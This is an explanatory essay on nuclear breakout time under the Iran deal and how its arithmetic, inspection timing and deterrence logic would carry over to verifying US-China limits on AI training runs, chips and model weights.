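# Breakout time and the value of verification when AI capability can be built quickly

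## What is breakout time, and what would it mean for AI?

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough fissile material for one nuclear weapon after deciding to do so. Diplomats and arms-control analysts use it to judge how close a country with a civilian nuclear programme is to having a bomb. The term became widely known through the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), a 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Iran negotiated the agreement with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union.

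Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank, distinguishes a legal sense of "breakout" from a technical one. In law, a state breaks out when it abandons its commitments under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, from which North Korea withdrew in 2003. Technically, it breaks out when it achieves a nuclear weapons capability before diplomatic pressure or military action can stop it. The technical sense is why people estimate breakout time, because whether a year is long or short depends on how soon other states would notice the attempt and how soon they could respond.

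Agreements that limit artificial intelligence (AI) would raise the same question. Suppose the United States and China agreed not to build AI systems beyond some level of capability, and one of them later decided to break the agreement. If the forbidden system took years to build, inspections every few months would give the other side ample warning. If it took only weeks, because the cheater could start from a system it already had, an inspection might show little more than whether the country was complying that day. Analysts have studied this problem for uranium for far longer, and much of what they learned applies to AI, including the flaws of breakout time as a measure.

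### The arithmetic of enrichment

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of the isotope U-238. Only about 0.7% is U-235, the isotope needed for a bomb, and weapons typically use uranium with about 90% U-235. Raising the share of U-235 is called enrichment. Iran does it with centrifuges, machines that spin uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a gaseous uranium compound, so fast that the slightly heavier molecules containing U-238 separate from the rest. A single centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers connect many of them into cascades, which produce a stream of enriched gas and a waste stream of depleted gas, the "tails".

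The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, uses a "significant quantity" as its benchmark for how much material is enough for a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kg of U-235. *Uranium*, a chapter of the Belfer Center's guide to the Iran deal, converts this to about 28 kg of 90% enriched uranium metal, or about 40 kg of UF6 gas at the same enrichment.

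Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units (SWU), which account for both the amount of material and how far it is enriched. Four factors then determine a state's breakout time: the size of its existing uranium stock, the enrichment level of that stock, the number of its centrifuges, and the efficiency of each.

Olli Heinonen, a former deputy director-general for safeguards at the IAEA, set out the figures in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015), a fact sheet that he wrote while the negotiators were closing in on a deal. To get from natural uranium to one significant quantity takes about 5,000 SWU. Iran's standard machine, the first-generation IR-1, had been delivering 0.75 to 1 SWU a year. The deal let Iran enrich with 5,060 of them. The sum is then a division:

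breakout time = separative work needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × work per centrifuge per year)

If each machine delivers 1 SWU a year, 5,060 machines take 0.99 years to deliver the 5,000 SWU needed for breakout. At 0.75 SWU each, they deliver only 3,795 SWU a year, and breakout takes 1.32 years. This is why American officials put breakout time under the deal at roughly a year.

This version assumes that Iran starts from natural uranium. Any state with a running enrichment plant has a much better starting material. Richard Garwin, the physicist who designed the first test of a hydrogen bomb, built a spreadsheet for this calculation, and Henderson published its results for the separative work needed from three starting materials, with tails of 0.4%. The last two columns below scale these figures to 28 kg of product and divide by the output of 5,060 IR-1s at 1 SWU a year each.

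| Starting material | SWU per kg of 90% uranium | SWU for one bomb's worth | Time with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium (0.711% U-235) | 170.42 | about 4,770 | 11 months |
| Low-enriched uranium (3.67%) | 63.29 | about 1,770 | 4 months |
| Uranium at 19.75% | 17.70 | about 500 | 5 weeks |

Nearly all the work of enriching uranium to 90% is done by the time it reaches 20%, because most of the U-238 has already been removed. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of U-238 for each atom of U-235. At 3.67% enrichment, 26 remain, and at 19.75%, only four. Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, two Princeton researchers, described low-enriched uranium as "stored enrichment work", a phrase that is also useful in discussing AI.

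The JCPOA allowed Iran to keep 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. Making enough material for a bomb would take roughly 1,000 kg, so the rest of the feed would have to be natural uranium. By the table's figures, using the permitted stock lowers the total work from about 4,770 SWU to about 3,900, and the breakout time to between nine and twelve months, depending on the assumed performance of the IR-1. Heinonen found a similar effect with 6,500 centrifuges, where a stock of 500 kg shortened the breakout time from nine months to seven or eight.

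The estimate goes back up when it accounts for real cascades, because Garwin's spreadsheet describes an ideal one. According to the Belfer chapter, the official estimate used the observed output of the IR-1, which was several times below its theoretical capacity. It also used the existing layout of the cascades at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, which suited the production of reactor fuel but was poorly suited to weapons-grade material. Iran would have had to rearrange the cascades, losing machines and wasting some uranium in the process, and it had never produced weapons-grade uranium before. These corrections are harder to quantify than the division above, and they account for a good part of the disagreement between experts.

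### How the deal moved the estimate

Before the deal, Iran had about 19,500 centrifuges installed, nearly 10,000 of them enriching uranium, and about 7.6 tonnes of low-enriched uranium as gas. The Belfer chapter put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Under the deal, Iran moved about two-thirds of the installed machines into IAEA-monitored storage, leaving 6,104, of which only the 5,060 at Natanz could enrich uranium. It had to cut its enriched uranium from nearly 12 tonnes, in various chemical forms, to 300 kg, and enrich to no more than 3.67%. A second plant, deep underground at Fordow, could hold no nuclear material for 15 years. The deal also blocked the plutonium route to a bomb by requiring the redesign of a reactor at Arak and banning the reprocessing of its fuel, so the debate could concentrate on uranium.

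A one-year breakout time required cutting both the number of running centrifuges and the stock of low-enriched uranium. With 5,060 centrifuges and the old stock, the table gives about four months. With the stock down to 300 kg and every installed centrifuge still running, it gives about two months. The negotiators also needed the cap on enrichment level, to keep each kilogram of the stock from becoming more useful for a breakout.

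They also accepted that the one-year breakout time would not last. The limit on centrifuge numbers at Natanz ran for 10 years, and the limits on stock and enrichment level ran for 15. From year 11, Iran could begin to replace the IR-1s with the IR-2m and IR-4, which experts expected to be three to five times as powerful, and later with still better machines. Some contributors to the Belfer guide expected breakout time in year 15 to be two to three months, as it was before the deal, while others expected a few weeks. Heinonen thought research on advanced centrifuges was perhaps the most important threat to the one-year buffer, because he estimated that the newest designs were ten to twenty times as efficient as the IR-1. Iran would need far fewer of them for the same output and could fit them into a smaller, less conspicuous building.

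### What the critics said, and the replies

Many people criticized the number in 2015, including both supporters and opponents of a deal. That March, Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) objected that breakout time can only be estimated, and that experts who start from the same data get different answers because they disagree about centrifuge efficiency, the time needed to rearrange cascades, and the recycling of waste. The figures already quoted illustrate this. Heinonen estimated four to six weeks for some 18,000 IR-1s with low-enriched feed, while the Belfer chapter gave two to three months for all of Iran's installed machines and its existing stock.

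Supporters of the deal answered that the IR-1, at least, had a long record. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* defended the assumption of 1 SWU a year as consistent with eight years of Iranian operation. It argued that Iran had probably not been hiding better performance, since it had every reason to build up its stock quickly. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020), more than a decade of IAEA reports had established the IR-1's output fairly well, and the United States reportedly had a cascade of IR-1s for testing its assumptions. Advanced machines had no such record. Estimates of breakout time could therefore easily be off by a factor of two, but on anybody's assumptions, fewer machines and a smaller stock meant a longer breakout time.

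A stronger version of the objection concerned the centrifuges in storage. Alan Kuperman, a professor at the University of Texas, argued in the New York Times that it was "laughable" to think a state dashing for the bomb would leave about 14,000 spare machines on the shelf. The Brookings reply conceded the point and estimated the effect from how fast Iran had installed centrifuges in the past. In its fastest two years, from November 2011 to November 2013, Iran installed about 5,000 in the first year and about 6,000 in the second. If it added machines at that pace from the first day of the dash, and each began to enrich at once, the simple estimate of twelve months would shrink to eight or nine, a real loss but far from a fatal one.

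The old pace may not have been the right guide. In February 2015 the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI), a think tank, published an essay hostile to the emerging deal. It pointed out that North Korea had reversed similar "disablement" measures faster than expected, and that analysts at the Institute for Science and International Security could not identify even a hypothetical measure that would take Iran more than six months to undo. If that was right, the one-year breakout time depended less on the storage arrangement than on inspectors noticing the installation work. The Brookings commentary assumed they would, because 13,000 extra centrifuges "would be hard to miss". FPRI also worried that Iran could cheat less visibly, by feigning trouble at a conversion plant or delays in transport, keeping its surplus uranium, and letting the stock grow. Heinonen had the same worry, which he called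 "creep-out".

Breakout time also excludes the work of turning the material into a bomb. Once Iran had enough weapons-grade gas, it would have had to turn the gas into powder and the powder into a metal core, assemble explosives around the core, and fit the result to a missile. Crisis Group estimated that these steps would take 6 to 18 months, depending on how far earlier Iranian research had gone, so people who take "two months" to mean a finished weapon are badly misled. The case for measuring only the time to produce fissile material is that outsiders can track this part. It takes the most resources and involves machines and gas that inspectors can weigh and photograph. The later steps, as the Arms Control Association conceded, are easier to hide and harder to quantify, so including them would make the metric more complete but much less reliable.

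Breakout estimates also assume that Iran would dash for the bomb at sites inspectors already visit. American intelligence agencies judged that Iran was more likely to attempt a "sneak-out", in which it would try to reach the bomb at hidden sites. Crisis Group observed that nearly every state that had sought nuclear weapons in the previous three decades had done so in secret, and that Iran had built both Natanz and Fordow covertly and declared them only after Western intelligence agencies exposed them. Heinonen added Iraq and Libya, whose programmes went unnoticed for a time, and the Russian centrifuge programme, which went undetected for years despite great intelligence efforts. Iran might also combine the two routes by making low-enriched uranium at a declared plant and enriching it to weapons grade at a small secret one.

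The deal's defenders mostly agreed, and argued that the two dangers called for different tools. Limits on centrifuges and enriched uranium made a rush to produce bomb material at declared sites slow and easy to notice. To guard against the hidden route, the deal required Iran to report more and gave the IAEA the right to timely inspections at undeclared sites. The Brookings commentary also defended letting Iran store its centrifuges as a way to prevent hidden production. It argued that if Iran had to destroy them, it would demand a factory to make replacements, and a legitimate factory would provide cover for an illegitimate one. The one-year breakout time applied only to the declared route, which Iran was less likely to take. No one had a comparable figure for the hidden route, because it would depend on how many centrifuges Iran had hidden.

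Finally, a single bomb is of little use. Every nuclear-armed state has tested its weapons, and a state with material for only one device must either trust an untested design or use up its only bomb in the test. Crisis Group therefore doubled the breakout time for a state that wants one bomb to test and one to keep, and multiplied it further for a small arsenal. FPRI, from the opposite political side, proposed a similar "effective" breakout time and thought that even three bombs' worth would be a gamble. Brookings argued that a state with a single crude device is in the most precarious position of all, because it is an obvious target for a pre-emptive strike. Defenders of the metric did not answer this objection satisfactorily. They argued instead that breakout time allows quick comparisons between possible deals. Gary Samore, who had coordinated arms-control policy in the Obama White House,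 said more bluntly that the administration needed the one-year figure "in order to sell the deal to Congress and U.S. allies".

Breakout time does not measure intent. Crisis Group remarked that Iran's nominal breakout time had stayed below six months for four years without Iran making a dash for a bomb. When it shrank again after the United States left the nuclear deal in 2018, the Arms Control Association still saw no sign that Iran had decided to build a weapon.

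### Training runs, chips and weights

A modern AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mainly of its weights, the hundreds of billions to trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Engineers set these numbers through a training run, an automated process in which computers feed the model very large amounts of data and gradually adjust the weights until the model performs well. Using the trained model is called inference, and the developer can do this as often as it likes.

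The amount of computation used to train an AI model is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, a four followed by 24 zeros. Ordinary computers are far too slow for this, so developers use thousands of specialised AI chips in large data centres. Quantities of chips are commonly given in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

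A developer can start with an existing model and train it further, for example to make it better at programming or to remove its tendency to refuse certain requests. This is called fine-tuning, and it costs a small fraction of what the original training run cost. Researchers also keep finding methods that reach a given capability with less computation, a trend called algorithmic progress.

### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

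For an AI agreement, breakout time is the time a party needs to reach a forbidden capability once it decides to break or leave the agreement. If the capability comes from a single large training run, the calculation has the same form as the one for uranium. Breakout time in days is the FLOP needed divided by the number of chips times the FLOP each chip performs per day.

| Nuclear term | Nearest AI counterpart | How well it fits |
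|---|---|---|
| Separative work (SWU) | Training computation (FLOP) | Well as a unit, but the FLOP needed for a given capability falls over time |
| Centrifuges, their number and efficiency | AI chips, their number and speed | Well: both are specialised and expensive |
| Stock of low-enriched uranium | Weights of existing models | Badly: anyone who holds weights can copy them |
| Significant quantity (25 kg of U-235) | A forbidden capability, or a FLOP threshold in its place | Badly: nobody has agreed on one |
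| Dash at declared sites | A forbidden training run in a known data centre | Well |
| Sneak-out | A covert project on hidden chips | Well in kind, though the evidence it leaves is different |

Weights pose the biggest problem. Like low-enriched uranium, they are stored work, because whoever holds a capable model's weights already has the results of most of the expensive computation and can fine-tune from there. The JCPOA could limit Iran's stock to 300 kg because uranium is a physical material that Iran could dilute or sell abroad, and the IAEA could weigh the cylinders. But a trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a phone, and a developer that deletes one copy in front of inspectors may keep another. Inspectors therefore can't verify a cap on copies in the same way. The cap on stock lengthened Iran's breakout time from four months to a year.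 An AI agreement would have to do without such a cap, or prevent the most dangerous weights from being created at all.

Copying also makes a first success much more valuable in AI than in nuclear weapons. The weakness of the nuclear metric was that one bomb is worth so little that a sensible state would wait until it had several. A state that trains one dangerous model can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. The AI counterpart to the months of weapon-building, if there is one, would be testing the model and connecting it to whatever it is meant to attack or control. How long that takes is uncertain and probably varies a lot with the capability.

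The separative work needed for a bomb hardly changes from one decade to the next. A clever designer may need somewhat less than 25 kg, but physics fixes the separative work for each kilogram. The FLOP needed for a given AI capability, by contrast, falls as researchers improve their methods, so a state's breakout time can shrink without any new chips. The nearest nuclear parallel is Iran's work on better centrifuges, which the JCPOA restricted because it could shorten breakout time. But better centrifuges had to be manufactured and installed, whereas a better training method can be sent as a document.

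AI's lack of an agreed significant quantity is partly a matter of diplomacy, since the IAEA's 25 kg is itself a convention, which the Belfer chapter calls somewhat arbitrary. The 25 kg figure works because the parties accept it and because it is close to a real physical requirement. Nobody can point to such a requirement for AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) states that nobody knows what scale of training would reach particularly dangerous capabilities, and it sets a low threshold for that reason. A party could therefore violate a FLOP limit and gain nothing of military interest, or use better methods to gain a lot while staying below it.

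### Two proposals

Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which regards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) as a threat to human survival. Their MIRI draft agreement proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and restrict research on better AI algorithms. It would also require monitoring of any facility with more than 16 H100-equivalents.

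That last number makes more sense as a breakout calculation. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a training run in practice gets perhaps half of that. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, the level at which monitoring starts, and about four years to reach the limit of 10^24. A small unmonitored cluster would therefore take years to do a forbidden training run, as long as nobody links many such clusters together and 10^24 remains the right limit. The margin on that limit is already thin. DeepSeek-R1 took only about four times as much computation, and Scher and colleagues expect a model trained at the limit to be more capable, potentially much more, by the time an agreement could come into effect.

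The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. The scenario is explicitly a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. AI continues to improve, mostly through growth in computing power, while the two governments deliberately slow the improvement of algorithms.

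### What governments have agreed

Governments have so far agreed to much less than either proposal would require. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In July, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the first of their kind under the Trump administration.

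The formal announcement followed Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September 2026. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a bilateral channel for "SI incidents". "Super intelligence" here is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, not the narrower concept in the MIRI draft. China's State Council published almost the same text with "AI" in place of "SI"; ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two versions side by side.

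On 10 November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, gave a little more detail about the dialogue. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other directly to serious incidents. He also said nobody should have illusions about their differences. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over Chinese objections. Three days later Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen, and Bessent afterwards told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted. In the Chinese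 account, carried by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to remain under human control, without mentioning the military. Neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Breakout time only makes sense if there is a limit to break, and the two governments have not set one on training runs, chips or model capabilities. An incident channel might one day speed up the response to a violation, and shared testing methods might help define a forbidden capability, but these are possible foundations at most. There is also little interest in Washington in going further. At the summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump said he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

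The most ambitious plan under discussion is a "pact" to unite the G20 countries around common AI standards, which Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to reach at a summit in Manchester in November 2027. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting from early December 2026, suggests that few people know what form the pact would take and that it would need American and Chinese approval. It also suggests that Burnham will probably begin with private talks when he takes over the G20 presidency from Trump in Miami later that month.

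## How much warning does an inspection give?

If governments did set a limit on training runs or model capabilities, they would want to learn of a violation while they could still do something about it. Evidence reaches the other parties only after a delay, and they then need time to agree on an answer and carry it out. They can stop a breakout only if

detection delay + response time < breakout time

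The warning time (breakout time minus detection delay) has to be longer than the response time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this condition to a mutual pause in AI development. A country that has paused stays ahead of a cheating rival only if it can detect the secret advance and restart its own programme before the rival catches up. If breakout takes four weeks and the response takes six, even evidence found on the first day comes too late.

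How quickly other countries can respond to a breakout depends on procedure as well as capability. The JCPOA gave the parties a 30-day process for resolving disputes over compliance. According to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*, world powers would have had difficulty rolling back a breakout faster than that, so its analysts treated a breakout time of four weeks as, in effect, a nuclear weapons capability. To reach that threshold with the permitted 300 kg of low-enriched uranium, Iran would have needed the equivalent of 65,000 IR-1 centrifuges, 13 times what the deal let it run. It would have needed only about 30,000 with 1,800 kg, the amount the analysts expected it to hold legally by the end of year 16.

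Misztal and Ruhe (2022), in *Iran's Short Breakout Time Under JCPOA 2.0*, set the threshold at two months. Adding up the deal's deadlines gives a similar figure. Iran could delay access to a suspicious undeclared site for up to 24 days, and a 30-day dispute afterwards would bring the total to 54 days before anyone had begun to respond.

### Timely warning

In 1946, a board of consultants led by David Lilienthal drew up a plan for the international control of atomic energy for Dean Acheson, then the US under-secretary of state. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* says that an adequate plan must provide reliable "danger signals" early enough for other nations to act. The board first looked for an inspection system that could do this, but concluded that inspection could not be the main safeguard as long as nations ran their own atomic industries. It proposed international ownership of the dangerous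 activities instead. The board expected its plan to give two to three years of warning, but that estimate depended on the belief that plutonium left long enough in a reactor would be unusable in weapons. Scientists from the wartime bomb project qualified this belief almost at once, and it proved to be wrong.

The Soviet Union turned down the American plan that grew out of the report, and governments came to rely on inspectors to check the accounts of national industries, an approach the board had rejected. In 1976 Albert Wohlstetter, an American nuclear strategist, criticized this system because countries could legally separate plutonium from used reactor fuel and stockpile it, and a small laboratory could turn the stockpile into metal in about a week. Even if inspectors did their job perfectly, they could report a diversion too late. Wohlstetter thought governments should change the rules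 so that states could not lawfully hold material only days away from a bomb.

Before the United States lets another country reprocess US-supplied fuel, a 1978 law requires officials to give "foremost consideration" to whether they would have timely warning of a diversion, well before the country could make an explosive from the material. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the “Timely Warning” Standard*, contrasts this with the IAEA's more modest aim of "timely detection", which means detecting a diversion within the material's conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary estimates conversion times and uses them to set a timeliness goal for each kind of material, which is the longest that a diversion should go undetected.

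| Material | Estimated conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| The same as unused oxide or other pure compounds | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched and natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

In every row the goal is at least as long as the longest estimated conversion time, so inspectors who only just meet it give no warning. If the material is plutonium metal, the bomb parts could already have been ready for about three weeks. The goals are a compromise between timeliness and cost, since monthly visits to every plant that handles plutonium are already a heavy burden. The IAEA doesn't claim that the goals provide timely warning.

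A dispute over whether warning is purely a technical quantity arose in Washington in 1987, when the Reagan administration asked Congress to accept an agreement that approved Japanese reprocessing decades in advance. In its finding on timely warning, the administration considered Japan's industrial capabilities and its political and trading record as well as conversion times. Greenberg, a critic of the policy, argues that if such factors count, the warning test repeats the general assessment of proliferation risk, and Congress would have had no reason to single it out. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, objected that nobody could be confident about conversion times, safeguards and political relations over thirty years. A Senate resolution to block the agreement failed by 53 votes to 30.

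Thirty years is a long time to keep a detection standard fixed, even for plutonium, whose conversion time hardly changes. For AI, a fixed standard could fail much sooner. In an illustrative scenario from Gan's model, a rival needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader when the pause begins, but only 8.6 months a year later, because its stock of chips has grown. If the agreement required detection within a year and the rival began violating it a year into the pause, inspectors could detect the violation after ten months and still meet the standard, but the rival would already have overtaken the leader.

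### Which violations matter

During the Cold War, American officials also asked how much undetected cheating they could tolerate. The Congressional Research Service (1982) separated monitoring, the collection of data, from verification, in which officials assess the data and decide how significant a violation is and what response it needs. Gan notes that a May 1989 interagency paper on START, the treaty to cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear forces, similarly distinguished collecting information, evaluating the strategic significance of cheating, and having countermeasures available in time. Each of these steps uses up breakout time. A satellite photograph that arrives within a day does little good if analysts argue about it for two months, or if the agreed response is a weapon that takes five years to build.

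The usual test was whether a violation was "militarily significant". The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, testimony on the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, says that verification was meant to detect such violations in time to respond, and that the ability to do so would deter them. The Arms Control Association's *Verifying START* argues that both sides would keep such large arsenals that only large-scale cheating would matter, and that this would be easy to detect. Inspectors could therefore miss a few hidden missiles for years without the military balance changing.

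That slack came from the size of the arsenals. A country with no bomb gains a great deal from its first few, so a far smaller violation matters. In AI, how much a violation matters depends on what the forbidden system can do. A model slightly above a FLOP limit may matter as little as a few hidden missiles did when arsenals were large, which leaves analysts time to debate it. A model that could automate AI research might be significant as soon as training ends.

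### A visit every 13 weeks

Suppose inspectors visit every 13 weeks and immediately recognise any violation in progress. If a party breaks the agreement at a random time, the next visit comes 6.5 weeks later on average and 13 weeks later at most. If the breakout takes 52 weeks, the other parties have 45.5 weeks of warning on average and 39 at worst. They could lose several months to disagreement and still act in time.

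If the breakout takes four weeks, the chance that a visit falls within it is 4/13, or 31%. When one does, an average of two weeks remain, because the visit is equally likely to come at any point in those four weeks. The table extends the calculation to other breakout times. Its last column assumes a response time of four weeks, roughly the length of the JCPOA's dispute process.

| Breakout time | Chance that a visit catches it in progress | Average warning if it does | Chance of at least 4 weeks' warning |
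|---|---|---|---|
| 52 weeks | 100% | 45.5 weeks | 100% |
| 26 weeks | 100% | 19.5 weeks | 100% |
| 13 weeks | 100% | 6.5 weeks | 69% |
| 8 weeks | 62% | 4 weeks | 31% |
| 4 weeks | 31% | 2 weeks | 0% |

At 13 weeks inspectors still catch every violation, but nearly a third of the time they catch it too late. To guarantee enough warning, the inspection interval P must be no longer than the breakout time B minus the response time R:

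P ≤ B − R

If a response takes four weeks, inspectors can leave up to 48 weeks between visits when breakout takes 52 weeks, but only four when it takes eight. A 5-week breakout would require weekly visits, and no schedule is good enough for a 4-week breakout.

By the same arithmetic, a clean inspection rules out the forbidden capability at a site only for as long as a breakout takes. If inspectors find nothing on 1 March and a breakout takes 52 weeks, the other parties know that the capability can't exist there before the end of February next year. If a breakout takes four weeks, they know this only until 29 March, and have no such assurance for the nine weeks before the next visit. A snapshot check therefore loses value as breakout time falls, because it is just as accurate about the day of the visit but supports a much shorter prediction.

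### Missed violations and chosen dates

Suppose each visit has an even chance of missing a violation in progress, independently of the other visits. Four visits fall within a 52-week breakout, and the chance that all four miss it is 1 in 16, so inspectors catch 94% of such breakouts, with an average of 36 weeks left. For the 4-week breakout, the chance of catching it halves to 15%. A slow breakout thus makes up for mediocre inspectors by giving them several chances to catch it.

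The 94% depends heavily on the assumption that the visits are independent. If the violation is at a hidden site and inspectors keep visiting the declared one, every visit fails for the same reason, so four visits are no more likely to detect it than one. Frequent inspections are therefore much more useful against a dash at declared sites than against a sneak-out.

A violator also won't pick its start date at random. If it knows that inspectors come every 13 weeks, it can begin a 4-week breakout the day after they leave and finish about nine weeks before they return, so the 31% in the table falls to zero. Game theorists have worked on this problem for decades. *Compliance Quantified* (1996), by Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, treats verification as a contest between an inspector and an inspected party, each choosing its strategy in the expectation that the other will choose well.

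In the simplest timing problem, which the mathematician Harvey Diamond solved in 1982, an inspector makes one surprise check during the year and a full check at the end. If the surprise check always comes in the middle of the year, a violator that starts at the beginning of the year or just after the check goes undetected for 26 weeks. If the inspector instead picks the date at random from roughly the first 33 weeks, with later dates somewhat more likely, the expected delay before detection falls to 52/e weeks, about 19, and no choice of starting date can make it longer. This result assumes that the violator can't tell whether the surprise check has already taken place. If it can, it will wait for the check and then start.

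To remove that advantage, inspectors must be equally likely to visit on any day, however recent their last visit was. The table below compares this schedule with fixed dates, both averaging one visit every 13 weeks, and with continuous monitoring that takes three days to confirm an alarm. In all three cases, the violator picks the best moment to start and no check misses a violation.

| Type of check | 52-week breakout | 4-week breakout |
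|---|---|---|
| Fixed, known dates | Always caught, 39 weeks left | Never caught |
| Random dates | Caught 98% of the time, 40 weeks left on average | Caught 26% of the time, 2 weeks left on average |
| Continuous monitoring | Always caught, over 51 weeks left | Always caught, 3.5 weeks left |

Random inspection dates add almost nothing against a slow breakout, and detection is no longer certain, because occasionally a year passes without a visit. They raise the chance of detecting a fast breakout from zero to about a quarter, which may be enough to deter a cautious government but leaves other states unprotected most of the time. Random visits also require a state to admit inspectors at any moment, which few states like.

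Continuous monitoring is the only type in the table fast enough for a 4-week breakout. The IAEA already does a version of this with cameras and seals, and under the JCPOA its instruments measured enrichment levels in the pipes at Natanz. But continuous monitoring covers only the places where equipment is installed, and it generates false alarms. If 200 monitored sites each produce one false alarm every 200 days, inspectors have to explain one a day, and a real alarm may have to wait. Confirming it could then easily take two weeks instead of three days, which would use up half of the breakout time.

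### Finding out afterwards

A visit in week 13 gives no warning of a breakout that ended in week 4, but it may still turn up evidence. Whether this is worth anything depends on what a government expects to happen if others find out. In the standard inspection game, a violator gains G if nobody finds out and loses L if somebody does. With a probability p of discovery, early or late, it does better to comply if

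p > G / (G + L)

A one-in-three chance of discovery is enough to deter evasion if the loss from being caught is twice the gain from succeeding, but the chance must exceed 80% if the loss is only a quarter of the gain. *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, a study from the START period, adds that inspections can change how much evasion is worth. For example, short-notice visits might force a cheat into small, inconvenient sites where it produces less, so its gain falls as the chance of discovery rises.

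Inspections can therefore deter a breakout even when they would usually fail to stop one. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection in time is enough to make cheating unattractive. But a government that attempts a breakout anyway, because it misjudges the odds or values success more than expected, would succeed 68% of the time.

Late discovery also deters only if the violator can still be punished. North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, and the sanctions that followed have not made it give up its weapons, partly because attacking it had become more dangerous. L is small for a state whose violation protects it from punishment, as an AI system would if it gave its owner a decisive military advantage within weeks. If the gain were commercial, or took years to matter, trade sanctions or a cut in chip supplies could still outweigh it, and proof after the fact would keep much of its deterrent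 value. The evidence would also need to last, because a state that can erase all traces of a violation in a month has to fear inspectors only until then.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Biological weapons have always been quick to produce, which makes a ban on them hard to verify. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them but has no inspectorate. A bacterium that divides every half hour multiplies a thousandfold in five hours. A vaccine plant has most of the equipment needed to make a weapon agent, and its staff can sterilise the tanks afterwards. By the reasoning above, a visit every few months would give almost no warning.

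The record before 2001 was discouraging. The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then violated it by secretly running a large weapons programme, partly under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat. In 1979 an anthrax leak from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. In Iraq, United Nations inspectors had far greater powers than any treaty would have given them, but when they visited the Al Hakam plant in 1991, the Iraqis passed it off as an animal-feed factory. The inspectors' best evidence came later from trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents.

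Negotiators in Geneva began work in 1995 on a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention. The 2001 compromise text would have required states to declare their most relevant facilities, allowed visits to randomly chosen ones, and provided for investigations of suspected violations. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected it on 25 July 2001, and the talks collapsed because they required consensus. He argued that the protocol would neither make compliance verifiable nor deter a determined violator, and that visits would put biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. The Bush administration thought no redrafting would solve these problems, and in December it proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

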